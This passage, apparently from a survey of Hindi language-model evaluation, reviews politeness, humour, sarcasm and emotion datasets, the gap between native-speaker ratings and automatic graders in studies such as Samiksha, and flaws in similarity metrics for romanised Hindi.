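Scoring has to cover whole conversations, because rare slips add up. If a model used the wrong level of politeness in 2% of its replies, independently each time, about a third of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one slip (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). The test's designers also have to decide whether everyday mixtures such as *aap bharo* count as mistakes.

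That decision depends on who writes the answer key. People in Lucknow have a reputation for using *aap* even with children, and people in Mumbai for using *tum* or *tu* with strangers. A retired teacher may find *tum* from a machine disrespectful, while a teenager may find *aap* cold. PLUM's Hindi annotators all came from one institution, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts don't represent regional variation.

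Hindi speakers can nearly always identify which honorific form a writer chose, but they agree less on which form they would use themselves. In the Wikipedia study, two native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics labelled the forms in 100 articles and agreed on 99% of them (kappa 0.97). When the researchers asked which form they would use for the same kind of article, their agreement score fell to 0.75.

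Some theorists would go further and reject any answer key. Kumar describes a strong view in which no expression is polite in itself, because people negotiate politeness as they talk. Kumar adopts a weaker version, in which some forms are so conventional that speakers expect them. A bank's *aap* to a customer is surely one of these, so it is still worth testing even though families differ over how to address a mother.

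For less settled cases, a test could score each reply by the share of speakers who accept it. Suppose 20 Hindi speakers of different ages and regions judge the study assistant's reply, and all 20 accept *aap*, 12 accept *tum* and one accepts *tu*. The three replies could earn 1, 0.6 and 0.05 points. A panel drawn mostly from Delhi would still favour Delhi usage, so evaluators should also report the results separately by region and age. A company with mostly young users in Mumbai could then give more weight to the judgments of similar speakers.

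## Humour and emotional expression: what labelled Hindi data can test

A bank customer writes *Wah, kya service hai! Loan se pehle budhapa aa gaya* ("Wow, what service! Old age got here before the loan did"). An assistant that thanks her for the compliment has missed her sarcasm, even if it addresses her with the polite *aap* throughout.

Most research on this problem uses labelled data, meaning texts that people have sorted into categories such as "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic". A model sorts the same texts and gets credit each time its choice matches theirs. This measures whether the model recognises a joke or a feeling, but not whether it can reply well. A model could correctly label the customer's message as sarcastic and then make a joke about her age. Nearly all the Hindi data on humour and emotion test only recognition.

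### Sitcom lines and tweets

*M2H2* (Chauhan, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses 6,191 lines of dialogue from 13 episodes of the Hindi sitcom *Shrimaan Shrimati Phir Se*. Three PhD students marked each line as humorous or not, and about a third were labelled humorous. The students' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Many of the humorous lines, such as *Ye log mujhe bahut maar rahe hain* ("These people are beating me up badly") and "Staff people! I mean", are funny only in their scene, not on the page. The researchers measured their systems by F1, which here combines the share of a system's "humorous" labels that are right with the share of humorous lines it finds. Their best system scored 67.7 out of 100 using the words alone and 71.7 with sound and pictures added. It still missed the line about the beating, because the actor looks and sounds miserable.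 A text assistant tested on these lines would lose marks for missing jokes that no reader could get from the text. *Multi-modal Sarcasm Detection and Humor Classification in Code-mixed Conversations* (Bedi, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar set of Hinglish dialogue, labelled for sarcasm as well as humour.

Tweets are closer to what people type to an assistant. In 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues released 2,951 Hinglish tweets labelled for humour. *A Corpus of English-Hindi Code-Mixed Tweets for Sarcasm Detection* (Swami, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) presents 5,250 tweets labelled for sarcasm, of which only 504 are sarcastic. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was about 0.8 for both sets. Both are much smaller than one English humour set, which has 200,000 texts.

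*Did you really mean what you said?* (2020) describes a much larger Hinglish set of 100,000 tweets, but its labels come from hashtags. Tweets found through #sarcasm or #irony are labelled sarcastic, and those found through general tags such as #cricket or #bollywood are labelled sincere. A sarcastic remark about a batsman therefore counts as sincere unless its writer tagged it as sarcasm, and a program could score well by learning that tweets about cricket are usually labelled sincere.

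Labels from human readers have a different weakness, because readers can miss sarcasm that the writer intended. The dataset from Swami and colleagues includes the tweet *Fir bhi mera bharat mahaan. #Sarcasm* ("Even so, my India is great"), which uses a patriotic slogan that Indians often quote ironically. The annotators labelled it not sarcastic, although the writer had tagged it as sarcasm.

Other Hinglish humour combines words with images. *Memotion 3* (2023) provides 10,000 memes, each labelled for how funny, sarcastic, offensive and motivational it is.

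### Does GPT-4 get the joke?

Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024), in *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies*, tested language models on the two 2018 tweet sets, using a few labelled tweets in the prompt as examples. The first row below, which is not from their paper, gives the F1 score (out of 1) of a program that answers "yes" to every tweet, calculated from the number of tweets of each kind in their tests.

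| System | Humour | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every tweet | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Best smaller model trained for the task | 0.83 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 did no better on humour than a program that labels everything as funny. It clearly detected some sarcasm, although some of the tweets contain the hashtag #sarcasm, which makes the task easier. The last row shows the best of many versions that the researchers trained, so its score is slightly inflated.

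GPT-4 scored 0.76 on Hinglish sarcasm with no examples in the prompt, but no more than 0.17 when the prompt included English news headlines as examples. A company that reuses an English prompt and its examples for its Hindi service could have the same problem.

Mazumder and colleagues also asked the models to explain their labels. One tweet reads *So jao sab, kal Monday hai* ("Go to sleep, everyone, tomorrow is Monday"). Llama labelled it humorous and translated it as "So go everyone, it's Monday". It mistook the Hindi *so* ("sleep") for the English "so" and described the tweet as a Friday farewell used on the wrong day. The annotators had labelled the tweet not humorous, so Llama's label was marked wrong. If they had labelled it humorous, Llama's label would have been marked correct despite the misreading.

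### A pun about rivers

Aggarwal, Mathur and Mamidi (2018) give this example in *Automatic Target Recovery for Hindi-English Code Mixed Puns*: "Rivers can't hear because *woh behri hoti hai*." The Hindi half means "they are deaf". The joke works because *behri* ("deaf") sounds almost the same as *beh rahi* ("flowing"), so the listener hears both.

| Version | What is left |
|---|---|
| Rivers can't hear because *woh behri hoti hai*. | Both meanings |
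| Rivers can't hear because they are deaf. | A reason that explains nothing |
| Rivers can't hear because they are flowing. | A strange claim about rivers |

No English word sounds like both "deaf" and "flowing", so a translator has to choose one meaning. If the "deaf" version keeps its original label, "humorous", in a test, a model that correctly answers "not humorous" gets no credit, and a model that gets credit for answering "humorous" may only have noticed that the sentence is built like a riddle. A question about which two meanings the pun combines has no correct answer in the translated version.

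The same thing happens when English jokes are translated into Hindi, the usual direction for benchmarks. Mazumder and colleagues couldn't find a suitable Hindi humour dataset, so they put English jokes through Google Translate and kept the labels. "What does a sheep in denial say? Nahhhh" became इनकार में भेड़ क्या कहती है? नहह (*Inkaar mein bhed kya kehti hai? Nahah*). The English joke works because a long "nah" sounds like bleating. In Hindi, "no" is *nahin* and sheep and goats say *mein-mein*, so *nahah* doesn't work as a refusal or a bleat. The researchers noticed that the translated jokes had lost their humour and left them out of their later experiments.

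Someone writing in Hindi from the start could ask what a conceited goat says. The answer is *main, main* ("me, me"), which is also roughly how a goat bleats. The joke is usable, but it is different from the sheep joke, so a model's scores on the two can't be compared directly.

Changing the script can spoil a pun. An advertisement for the dairy brand Amul played on the English legal term "bail" by using the idiom *Aa bail mujhe maar* ("Come, bull, hit me"), which people say of someone asking for trouble. The Hindi word for bull and the English legal term look identical in Latin letters, but in Devanagari the first is बैल and the second is usually बेल, so anyone converting the line has to choose one.

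Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a program to find the original phrase behind such puns, and it succeeded for 34 of 51 Amul advertisements. Finding the phrase is closer to understanding a joke than labelling it is. But the program predates modern assistants, and there doesn't seem to be a test from 2025 or 2026 in which current models explain or write Hindi jokes. Chinese has better resources. Yu, Hu and Wan (2025), in *CFunModel*, collected more than 160,000 entries for tasks that include writing jokes and choosing the right reply in crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue.

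### Why Hindi emotions look easier than English ones

Researchers have labelled emotion in many kinds of Hindi. *BHAAV* (Kumar, Chugh and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,304 sentences from short stories, which three native speakers sorted into anger, joy, suspense, sadness and neutral. *Exploring Multilingual Unseen Speaker Emotion Recognition* (2024) adds 8,734 speech clips from another sitcom, with seven categories. Singh, Priya and colleagues (2022) built the largest set of conversations, *EmoInHindi*. They staged 1,814 counselling conversations about crimes such as domestic violence and online harassment, with a person playing the machine. Three annotators gave each of the 44,247 turns one or more of 15 emotions, or "neutral", and rated the strength of each emotion from 1 to 3. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.84 for the emotions and 0.88 for their strength.

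*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison with English. It contains labelled texts in 28 languages, including 3,666 in Hindi and 5,651 in English. The labels are joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and a text can have several or none. The English part leaves out disgust. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition that used the same material. The scores below are F1 out of 100, averaged over the emotions.

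| System | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76.9 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6 | 65.6 |
| Organisers' trained baseline | 85.5 | 70.8 |
| Best competition entry | 92.6 | 82.3 |

Most systems did better in Hindi than in English because the Hindi sentences were easier to label, not because the systems understand Hindi speakers better. The English texts come from social media, mainly personal stories on Reddit. For Hindi, annotators made up emotional sentences on a given topic, such as family. People who write a sentence on request usually express one clear emotion. This makes the test easier, because a model has to find every emotion in a sentence. In the Hindi test, 77% of the sentences have exactly one emotion and 6% have several, compared with 39% and 49% in the English test.

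ChatGPT also wrote a few hundred of the Hindi and Marathi sentences. The competition paper reports that such sentences make up less than 1% of the data, but this seems to refer to the whole collection of over 100,000 texts. A few hundred would be more than 5% of the Hindi part. A high score on this set therefore shows that a model can identify plainly stated feelings in tidy Hindi. It is weak evidence that the model can identify the feelings in a message from someone who is angry with her brother, worried about him and trying to hide both.

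Sets of six basic emotions like the one in BRIGHTER go back to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. *BhashaSutra* lists a dataset of Hindi song lyrics labelled instead with the *navarasa*, the nine moods of classical Indian art theory, which include heroism and peace. Neither scheme is obviously right for messages to an assistant, and a model can get credit only for feelings that the chosen scheme includes.

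### Whose reaction counts as normal

An assistant also has to guess how people feel about events when they don't say. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and similar models followed Western norms of emotion even when they answered in other languages. The study covered English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and the models it tested are now old.

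For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions about how a person would feel in some situation and translated them from English into five other languages, including Hindi. At least five people in each of six countries chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer became that country's label. Translation harms these questions less than it harms jokes, because people in each country supplied new labels.

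One question is how you would feel if your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input. The American label is anger, while the Indian and German labels are neutral, so the difference is not simply between India and the West. GPT-4 predicted anger for both the United States and India, even when the prompt said "You live in India".

GPT-4 matched the American label on 60% of the questions but the Indian label on only 40%, whether the prompt was in English or Hindi. Some of that gap comes from the labels, because a program that always answered "neutral" would match 50.5% of the American labels but at most 42% of the Indian ones. The 42% limit comes from comparing the Indian labels with the German ones, which are 87% neutral. The two sets match on only 29% of the questions, so the Indian label can be neutral on at most those 29% plus the 13% where the German label isn't neutral.

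When Belay and colleagues counted only whether a reaction was positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4 matched 62% of the Indian labels with a Hindi prompt and 67% of the American ones. Joy is the only positive emotion on the list, so GPT-4's main difficulty with the Indian labels was probably telling unpleasant emotions apart. This matters because a person who feels guilty needs a different reply from one who feels angry.

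In Belay and colleagues' tables, GPT-4 scored 40% in Hindi when the prompt named India and 41% when it didn't. This contradicts their claim that naming the country raised the score by 21 points. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show whether current models still lean towards American reactions.

### When annotators disagree

In all these scores, the majority's label counts as correct, but two people can disagree about whether a tweet is funny without either being mistaken. One tweet labelled humorous in the Hinglish set rhymes *chamatkaar* ("miracle") with *balatkaar* ("rape") to complain that people judge two political parties by different standards. Many readers would not find it funny, but the label doesn't record their disagreement.

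Muhammad and colleagues publish every annotator's labels for BRIGHTER, because disagreement can itself be informative. Combining the labels into a single answer can hide much of that disagreement. Each annotator rates an emotion from 0 to 3, and the emotion counts as present if at least two people rate it above 0 and the average is above 0.5. The ratings below are invented.

| Ratings for fear from five readers | Average | Final label |
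|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | No fear |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | Fear |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | No fear |

In the last row, one reader sees intense fear and the rule discards that judgement. Discarding it is reasonable for measuring what most people perceive but risky for an assistant, which would do better to ask a gentle question if even one reader in five sees someone in serious trouble.

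High agreement can also mislead. The three PhD students who labelled the sitcom may have agreed because they shared a sense of humour. BRIGHTER had 122 annotators for English and five for Hindi, too few to represent how Hindi speakers of different ages and regions read a sentence.

Still, some disagreement is just error. In Kumar's study of politeness, a better manual removed much of it. To separate error from real differences, researchers could show the same people the same texts again a month later. If a reader contradicts her earlier answer, the label is unreliable. If she repeats it, and other people of her age or region tend to agree with her, the difference is probably real, and a test should keep both answers.

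### Replying to someone in distress

EmoInHindi labels the emotion in its supportive replies, but not whether they would help. In one conversation, the counsellor tells a victim, "We understand your pain. Please calm down". The annotators labelled this as compassion, though people in distress often resent being told to calm down. The victim in that conversation opens with the same words as a victim in another, *Main thaga gaya hoon* ("I have been cheated"), but the annotators rated the sadness 3 in the first and 1 in the other.

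The Hindi is also odd. The second victim says that her husband betrayed her for another woman, so she is presumably a woman, but she uses the masculine *thaga gaya* instead of the feminine *thagi gayi*. The counsellor calls her *mere priya*, a literary "my dear" that sounds translated from English. A model that learned to imitate these replies could get the emotion label right but still write Hindi that no counsellor would speak.

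Many people don't name an emotion at all. They describe a physical complaint or talk about what they owe their family, as in these invented messages:

- *Sir bhaari rehta hai, neend nahin aati.* ("My head always feels heavy and I can't sleep.")
- *Main toot gayi to ghar kaun sambhalega?* ("If I fall apart, who will look after the family?")

The first message could come from someone with migraines or someone in mourning, and a good reply would allow for both. The English part of BRIGHTER takes some of its sentences from a dataset about emotions expressed through the body, but the Hindi part has no such source. The writer of the second message may take advice to put herself first, which is common in English self-help, as advice to abandon her family. But praise for her sacrifice could keep her from getting help.

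There seem to be no published tests in which Hindi speakers judge replies to messages like these, apart from health workers' remarks on empathy in broader evaluations. We therefore don't know how often current assistants notice the distress in the first message, whether those that do also ask about physical causes, whether the advice fits the writer's duties at home, or whether she feels better after reading it.

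Hindi researchers could copy the design of a Bangla study, *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), which uses real, anonymised counselling cases from Bangladesh. Licensed clinical psychologists and commercial language models both wrote replies, and psychologists checked the replies' scores. A Hindi version should also include ratings from people who have been in similar situations, because a psychologist can judge whether a reply is safe but may not know how it sounds to a woman who has told nobody else about her situation.

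## Ratings by native speakers compared with automatic grading

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues asked native speakers of 11 Indian languages, including Hindi and Indian English, to judge answers to everyday questions about health, money, law and education. They collected about 150,000 judgements from these speakers and more than a million from automatic graders, so the two sets of judgements can be compared on the same answers.

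Three organisations ran the project. Karya, an Indian company that pays people in rural and low-income communities for data work, recruited the writers and raters. Microsoft Research India designed the method and ran the automatic grading. The Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to involve the public in decisions about AI, helped plan the study.

### How the questions were chosen

The researchers first interviewed 14 civil society groups that work in the four subjects, including seven that had already launched their own chatbots. The groups described what people ask them and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers used the notes to identify eight themes per subject, such as loans and monthly instalments, government schemes, chronic illness, and family and marriage.

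Paid native speakers then wrote questions on these themes. They were trained to ask things they were curious about and to avoid questions that sounded like an exam. Language experts rejected questions that were too general, copied the examples or contained personal details. The final set has 23,785 questions, with at least 500 per subject in each language, so Hindi has more than 2,000.

One Hindi question comes from a woman who has to cook separate food for the older people in her household. It begins घर मे हर उम्र के लोग है ("There are people of all ages at home"). Standard spelling would put a dot over two of those words (में and हैं), and she later writes *kyuki* for *kyonki* ("because"). Her verb, *rehti*, shows that she is a woman, so a model can address her correctly.

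Each of 17 models received the questions with an instruction to answer only in the language of the question and in no more than 400 words. People rated 14 of them. The researchers dropped the other three after seeing that one answered in Latin letters, one wrote inconsistent Hindi, and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B had done very well on NVIDIA's Hindi tests, which apparently didn't detect this repetition.

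### Four scales and a choice between two answers

Raters scored single answers on four scales.

| Scale | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: irrelevant, incomplete, too long, too short | No problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Language: mistakes, bad word choice, poor flow, hard to understand | No problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would check it first | Would want an expert to check it |
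| Local knowledge | Complete | Partial | None |

The overall score is the average of the four scales, none of which measures whether the answer is correct. In an earlier pilot, the researchers asked raters to judge accuracy, but the raters weren't experts and found it difficult, so the researchers asked about trust instead. A confident, well-written answer with the wrong interest rate could therefore score 3.

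In a separate task, people saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one, or said that both were good or both were bad. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by whom they beat.

Four open models (Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and Sarvam-M) served as automatic graders. They did the same two jobs, using nearly the same wording.

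### First, second and last

The results for GPT-5 depend on who judged it and how.

| Judges | Task | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic graders | Scoring single answers | 1st of 17 |
| Automatic graders | Choosing between two answers | 1st of 14 |
| People | Scoring single answers, all languages | 14th of 14 |
| People | Scoring single answers, Hindi | 8th of 14 |
| People | Choosing between two answers, all languages | 2nd of 14 |

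Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox". For single answers, they report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.27 between people and graders. Tau takes every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so a correlation of 0.27 means that people and the automatic graders ordered about 58 pairs the same way and disagreed on 33. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 9% of the time. GPT-5 accounts for 13 of the 33 disagreements because it is first on one list and last on the other. Without GPT-5, the correlation would be about 0.49.

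The researchers also read 4,749 rated answers from five models, choosing ones on which two people had agreed or disagreed to varying degrees. They found GPT-5's answers wordy, full of jargon and abbreviations, and short of advice that an Indian user could act on. In one Indian English question, a badly paid contract worker says that the company never put the salary in writing, and feels stuck and unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested speaking to the personnel department, claiming unpaid wages under labour law, or resigning and asking for a final settlement, which is of little use to someone who feels unable to quit.

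### Why the rankings disagree

Neither a bias towards their own writing nor a bias towards long answers explains why the graders put GPT-5 first. Language models often score their own writing higher, and three of the four graders put their own model second, but none of the graders comes from OpenAI. On average, the graders also gave shorter answers higher scores.

A better explanation is that the graders didn't notice the faults that people complained about. The graders gave GPT-5 and Kimi K2 their highest scores for content (2.97 out of 3) and local knowledge (2.99), so they can hardly have marked answers down for being "too long" or showing "only a partial understanding". The researchers doubted that the graders could judge local knowledge, since the graders saw only the question and the answer, but kept the scale so that the graders' task would match the raters'.

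Grader bias can't be the full explanation, because people who compared answers also placed GPT-5 second overall and first in Kannada and Telugu. Comparing answers differs from rating them on the content and language scales, where answers lose points for faults but gain none for being especially useful, as in this invented example of two answers about a home loan.

| Scale | Detailed answer | Short answer |
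|---|---|---|
| Content | Too long: 2 | No problem: 3 |
| Language | Stiff words, poor flow: 1 | No problem: 3 |
| Trust | Would check it: 2 | Would check it: 2 |
| Local knowledge | Complete: 3 | Partial: 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Someone about to visit the bank might still choose the detailed answer, because it lists the papers to bring.

Raters also seem to have been stricter when they compared answers than when they scored them singly. They judged both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%, although single answers averaged 2.57 out of 3. Some raters may have used "both bad" to mean that neither answer was better. Either way, a high average on the single-answer scales doesn't mean that raters were happy with most answers.

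The gaps between models are also small. The model that human raters scored highest, Qwen3 235B Instruct, averaged 2.68, and GPT-5 was 0.25 lower. Since the overall score averages four scales, that is a difference of one point on one scale per answer. The difference is too large to be chance, because even the less frequently rated models had about 1,000 ratings each, which would give a margin of error of roughly 0.025 if scores for individual answers typically varied by 0.4. The automatic graders put GPT-5 ahead of Qwen3 235B Instruct by only 0.01, so they and the human raters agreed that the Qwen model was very good.

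GPT-5's eighth place in Hindi is much less certain. A thousand ratings spread over 11 languages is only about 90 in Hindi, which gives a margin of error of about 0.08. Hindi also had one of the smallest gaps between the best and worst models. With different questions, GPT-5 could easily have placed fifth or eleventh, so the paper's description of a "massive disagreement" over Hindi is too strong.

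Native speakers gave Hindi answers a slightly higher average (2.65) than Indian English ones (2.61), while the automatic graders gave Hindi 2.60 and Indian English 2.74. The human ratings don't show that the models write Hindi as well as English, because the two languages had different questions and raters, and the Hindi raters may have been more lenient. The automatic graders' Hindi average also includes the models that the researchers had excluded from human rating because of problems such as inconsistent Hindi.

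### Showing the graders what people thought

Bhat and colleagues then tried to bring two of the graders, Sarvam-M and Qwen3 235B Instruct, closer to human opinion by adding examples of human ratings to the grading prompt. The examples came from the same language and subject as the answer being graded, and included only cases in which both human raters had fully agreed.

The Qwen grader, which already agreed most closely with people, improved slightly. Sarvam-M's rank correlation with people rose by 80% and became statistically significant (the p-value fell from above 0.19 to 0.014). GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in Sarvam-M's new ranking.

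The longer prompt brings a useful improvement, but sixth is still far from last. The examples also leave out every answer on which people disagreed, so a grader that learns from them may get better at spotting clear faults without learning where Hindi speakers' tastes differ.

### What local experts wanted from an answer

Neither the human ratings nor the automatic grades showed much about whether following an answer would help, so the researchers held workshops on health, education and finance with 11 experts from six civil society groups.

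The health experts wanted short answers in plain, sympathetic language, with no doses or prescriptions. They also warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor. People who are afraid of what a doctor might find may choose the remedy and put off the visit. An ordinary rater could easily prefer an answer that offered both a remedy and advice to see a doctor, or mark an answer without a dose as "missing important details".

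In the education workshop, an expert from Nagaland, in the north-east, said that many young people there hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work, but the models kept recommending courses in digital technology and AI. The finance experts found that the answers relied on users having a bank account and knowing financial terms, while many of the women they work with borrow informally, travel little and lack documents. The experts wanted the chatbot to ask how much money a person needed and why, then work through a simple example with a realistic sum.

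All three groups wanted the assistant to ask questions before giving advice. Samiksha can't reward this because models get only one reply to each question. A reply that asked which state the user lived in would probably lose a point for not fully answering. Bhat and colleagues plan separate tests for questions that depend on location. They also acknowledge that the workshops dealt mostly with English answers, so the experts had little chance to comment on the Hindi.

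### Graders that agree with each other

Samiksha's graders agreed with one another on 92% of their choices between two answers. Test designers often treat such agreement as a sign that graders are reliable, but graders with similar training could make the same mistakes.

Four of the Samiksha researchers compared automatic grading with human ratings in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026). They used ratings from *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three people had independently rated each of 1,182 answers, 300 of them in Hindi. The researchers had five models grade the same answers and calculated how closely each pair of judges agreed. In the table, 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none.

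| What was rated | Two people | Two graders | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the first scale, which has requirements that anyone can check, an automatic grader agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. On the other two, automatic graders agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Agreement between people was low too, so a single person's rating isn't a very reliable standard either.

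Averaging the scores of several automatic graders brought them closer to people's scores on all three scales. The average matched an individual person only on the first scale, where two graders were enough. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar graders would fall short on the other two, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the graders make. They found no sign that graders favoured answers from their own model family.

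Automatic graders agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.45) but hardly at all with people (0.13) when choosing between two health answers from Samiksha's pilot in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Some of the low agreement with people may come from inconsistent human choices, but the released data don't identify individual raters, so nobody can check how well the people agreed with each other.

An automatic grader can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models reasonably well, because errors in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of answers. A company may therefore be able to use a grader to choose between two models even if the grader is too unreliable to approve single answers before they reach a customer. The errors don't cancel out when they all favour the same model, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.

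### Hindi tasks that graders do well

Automatic graders do much better when they only have to sort replies into well-defined categories. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models behave when told they are being tested, used Gemma 4 31B to decide whether each reply refused a request. A Hindi speaker checked 320 of its labels, and agreement was very high (kappa 0.91). The checker could see each label before judging it, which tends to raise agreement, but a second model working separately also reached similar decisions across the study's six languages (kappa 0.88).

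In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), GPT-5.1 sorted turns of medical conversations into categories. Its agreement with the average of two human annotators was 0.81 in Hindi and 0.85 in English, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.68 in Hindi. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 did better than a person, because an average is a steadier target than one annotator's opinion, and the study used only ten conversations per language.

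Automatic grading is harder when the boundaries between categories are unclear. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them, and the average agreement across languages was 0.63. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the overall figure only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Researchers can also test a grader without human ratings by damaging a good answer and checking whether the grader still picks the original. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with a small version of Qwen2.5 7B. The grader chose the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 81.5% in English, so it seemed no worse at grading Hindi. But when the damage consisted of repeating some of the answer's sentences, it chose the padded version in 25% of Hindi trials and 7.5% of English ones.

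With ten original answers per language, those percentages represent 10 and 3 out of 40 trials, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. KC's overall reliability score does not reflect the difference, because it penalises a grader for favouring padding only when this happens more than half the time. Hindi scores slightly higher than English, at 0.714 against 0.700. Another of the test's methods damages answers by removing capitalised names. Devanagari has no capital letters, so this method may have left some answers in that script undamaged.

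Few researchers check their graders this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used automatic graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the grader with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where graders least need checking. Ten papers used only GPT models as graders. The review recommends testing a grader on a sample in every language it will grade. OpenAI's IndQA also uses a model as its grader, but the announcement reports no such check for Hindi.

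### How an English copy gets a perfect score

Similarity formulas are cheaper than model graders but can make stranger mistakes. In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues published human ratings and similarity scores for their four models' romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada versions of the 142 English exchanges. One native speaker per language rated 24 answers, 72 in all, for naturalness, grammar, word choice, register and usability.

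The main formula, BGE-M3, turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the lists for the original English answer (a) and the romanised one (b) using cosine similarity:

(a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. If a model ignores the instruction and returns the English text, a and b are identical, so it scores 1.000. A good romanised answer uses different words, so it always scores lower. In the Telugu test, Qwen3.5-35B's English copies scored 1.000, while its real attempts at romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. A second formula, BERTScore, gave even empty answers a score of about 0.42.

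Sharma and colleagues avoided the worst of this by giving zero to English copies, empty answers, endless repetition and any answer containing letters from another script. The averages below include those zeros and cover all three languages.

| Model | Similarity, all answers (out of 1) | Native speakers, selected answers (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.790 | 10.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.786 | 9.30 |
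| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.686 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 4.48 |

The formula ranked the four models in the same order as the native speakers did, but it got the gaps between them wrong. Its scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude differed by only 0.004, while the speakers' ratings differed by 1.43 points, with the largest difference in naturalness. Its scores for Claude and Gemini differed by 0.100, while the speakers' ratings differed by only 0.39 points.

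Sharma and colleagues write that the formula underestimated the first gap by a factor of 357, but they got that number by dividing a gap in human ratings, scored out of 12, by a gap in similarity, scored out of 1. On a common scale, the human gap of 1.43 out of 12 is 0.119, about 30 times the similarity gap of 0.004. Even this comparison isn't fair, because the similarity averages cover every answer and the human averages cover only 72 answers.

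The researchers deliberately included among the 72 answers English copies with high scores, answers in the wrong script and answers on which the two formulas disagreed. This sample helps show how a formula fails, but it exaggerates how often it fails. It is also small, with only about 18 answers per model, six of them in Hindi, if the models were equally represented.

The results are less dramatic for Hindi, where Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on similarity (0.837 against 0.828) and neither produced an invalid answer. The paper gives no human scores for these two models in Hindi alone, so the gap of 1.43 points may come mainly from Telugu and Kannada. Qwen did far better in Hindi than in the other languages, scoring 8.28 out of 12. Eight of Gemini's 142 Hindi answers contained Devanagari, often just the word मानना (*manna*, "to believe"). These answers scored zero, although one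 Devanagari word would hardly trouble many Hindi speakers.

The Hindi scores also depend on one person's taste. The raters' comments described Gemini's language as too formal, and its Hindi answers used phrases such as *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural significance"), which suit a textbook better than a chat. Another Hindi speaker might mind this less. The paper is also inconsistent about style. According to its discussion, Claude's prose sounded the most natural, but the raters gave Claude 2.05 out of 3 for naturalness, below GPT-5.5's score of 2.49.

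Claude Opus 4.8 also graded these answers, but it did no better than the formulas. Its scores differed from the native speakers' by about four points out of 12 on average. It gave one of Gemini's answers 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3.

Results from other Indian languages may not help to correct a grader for Hindi. In *IndicTalk*, people preferred conversations in the native script in eight of the nine languages, and preferred Latin letters only in Hindi. With ten conversations per version, the Hindi result could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the habit many Hindi speakers have of typing in Latin letters.

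A program can detect copied English and stray Devanagari before answers are scored automatically, and using a reference answer in romanised Hindi would prevent leftover English from raising the score. People are still needed to judge register. To find out whether GPT-5.5 writes better romanised Hindi than Claude, several Hindi speakers would need to rate the same random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

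## Real messages from patients to a health service

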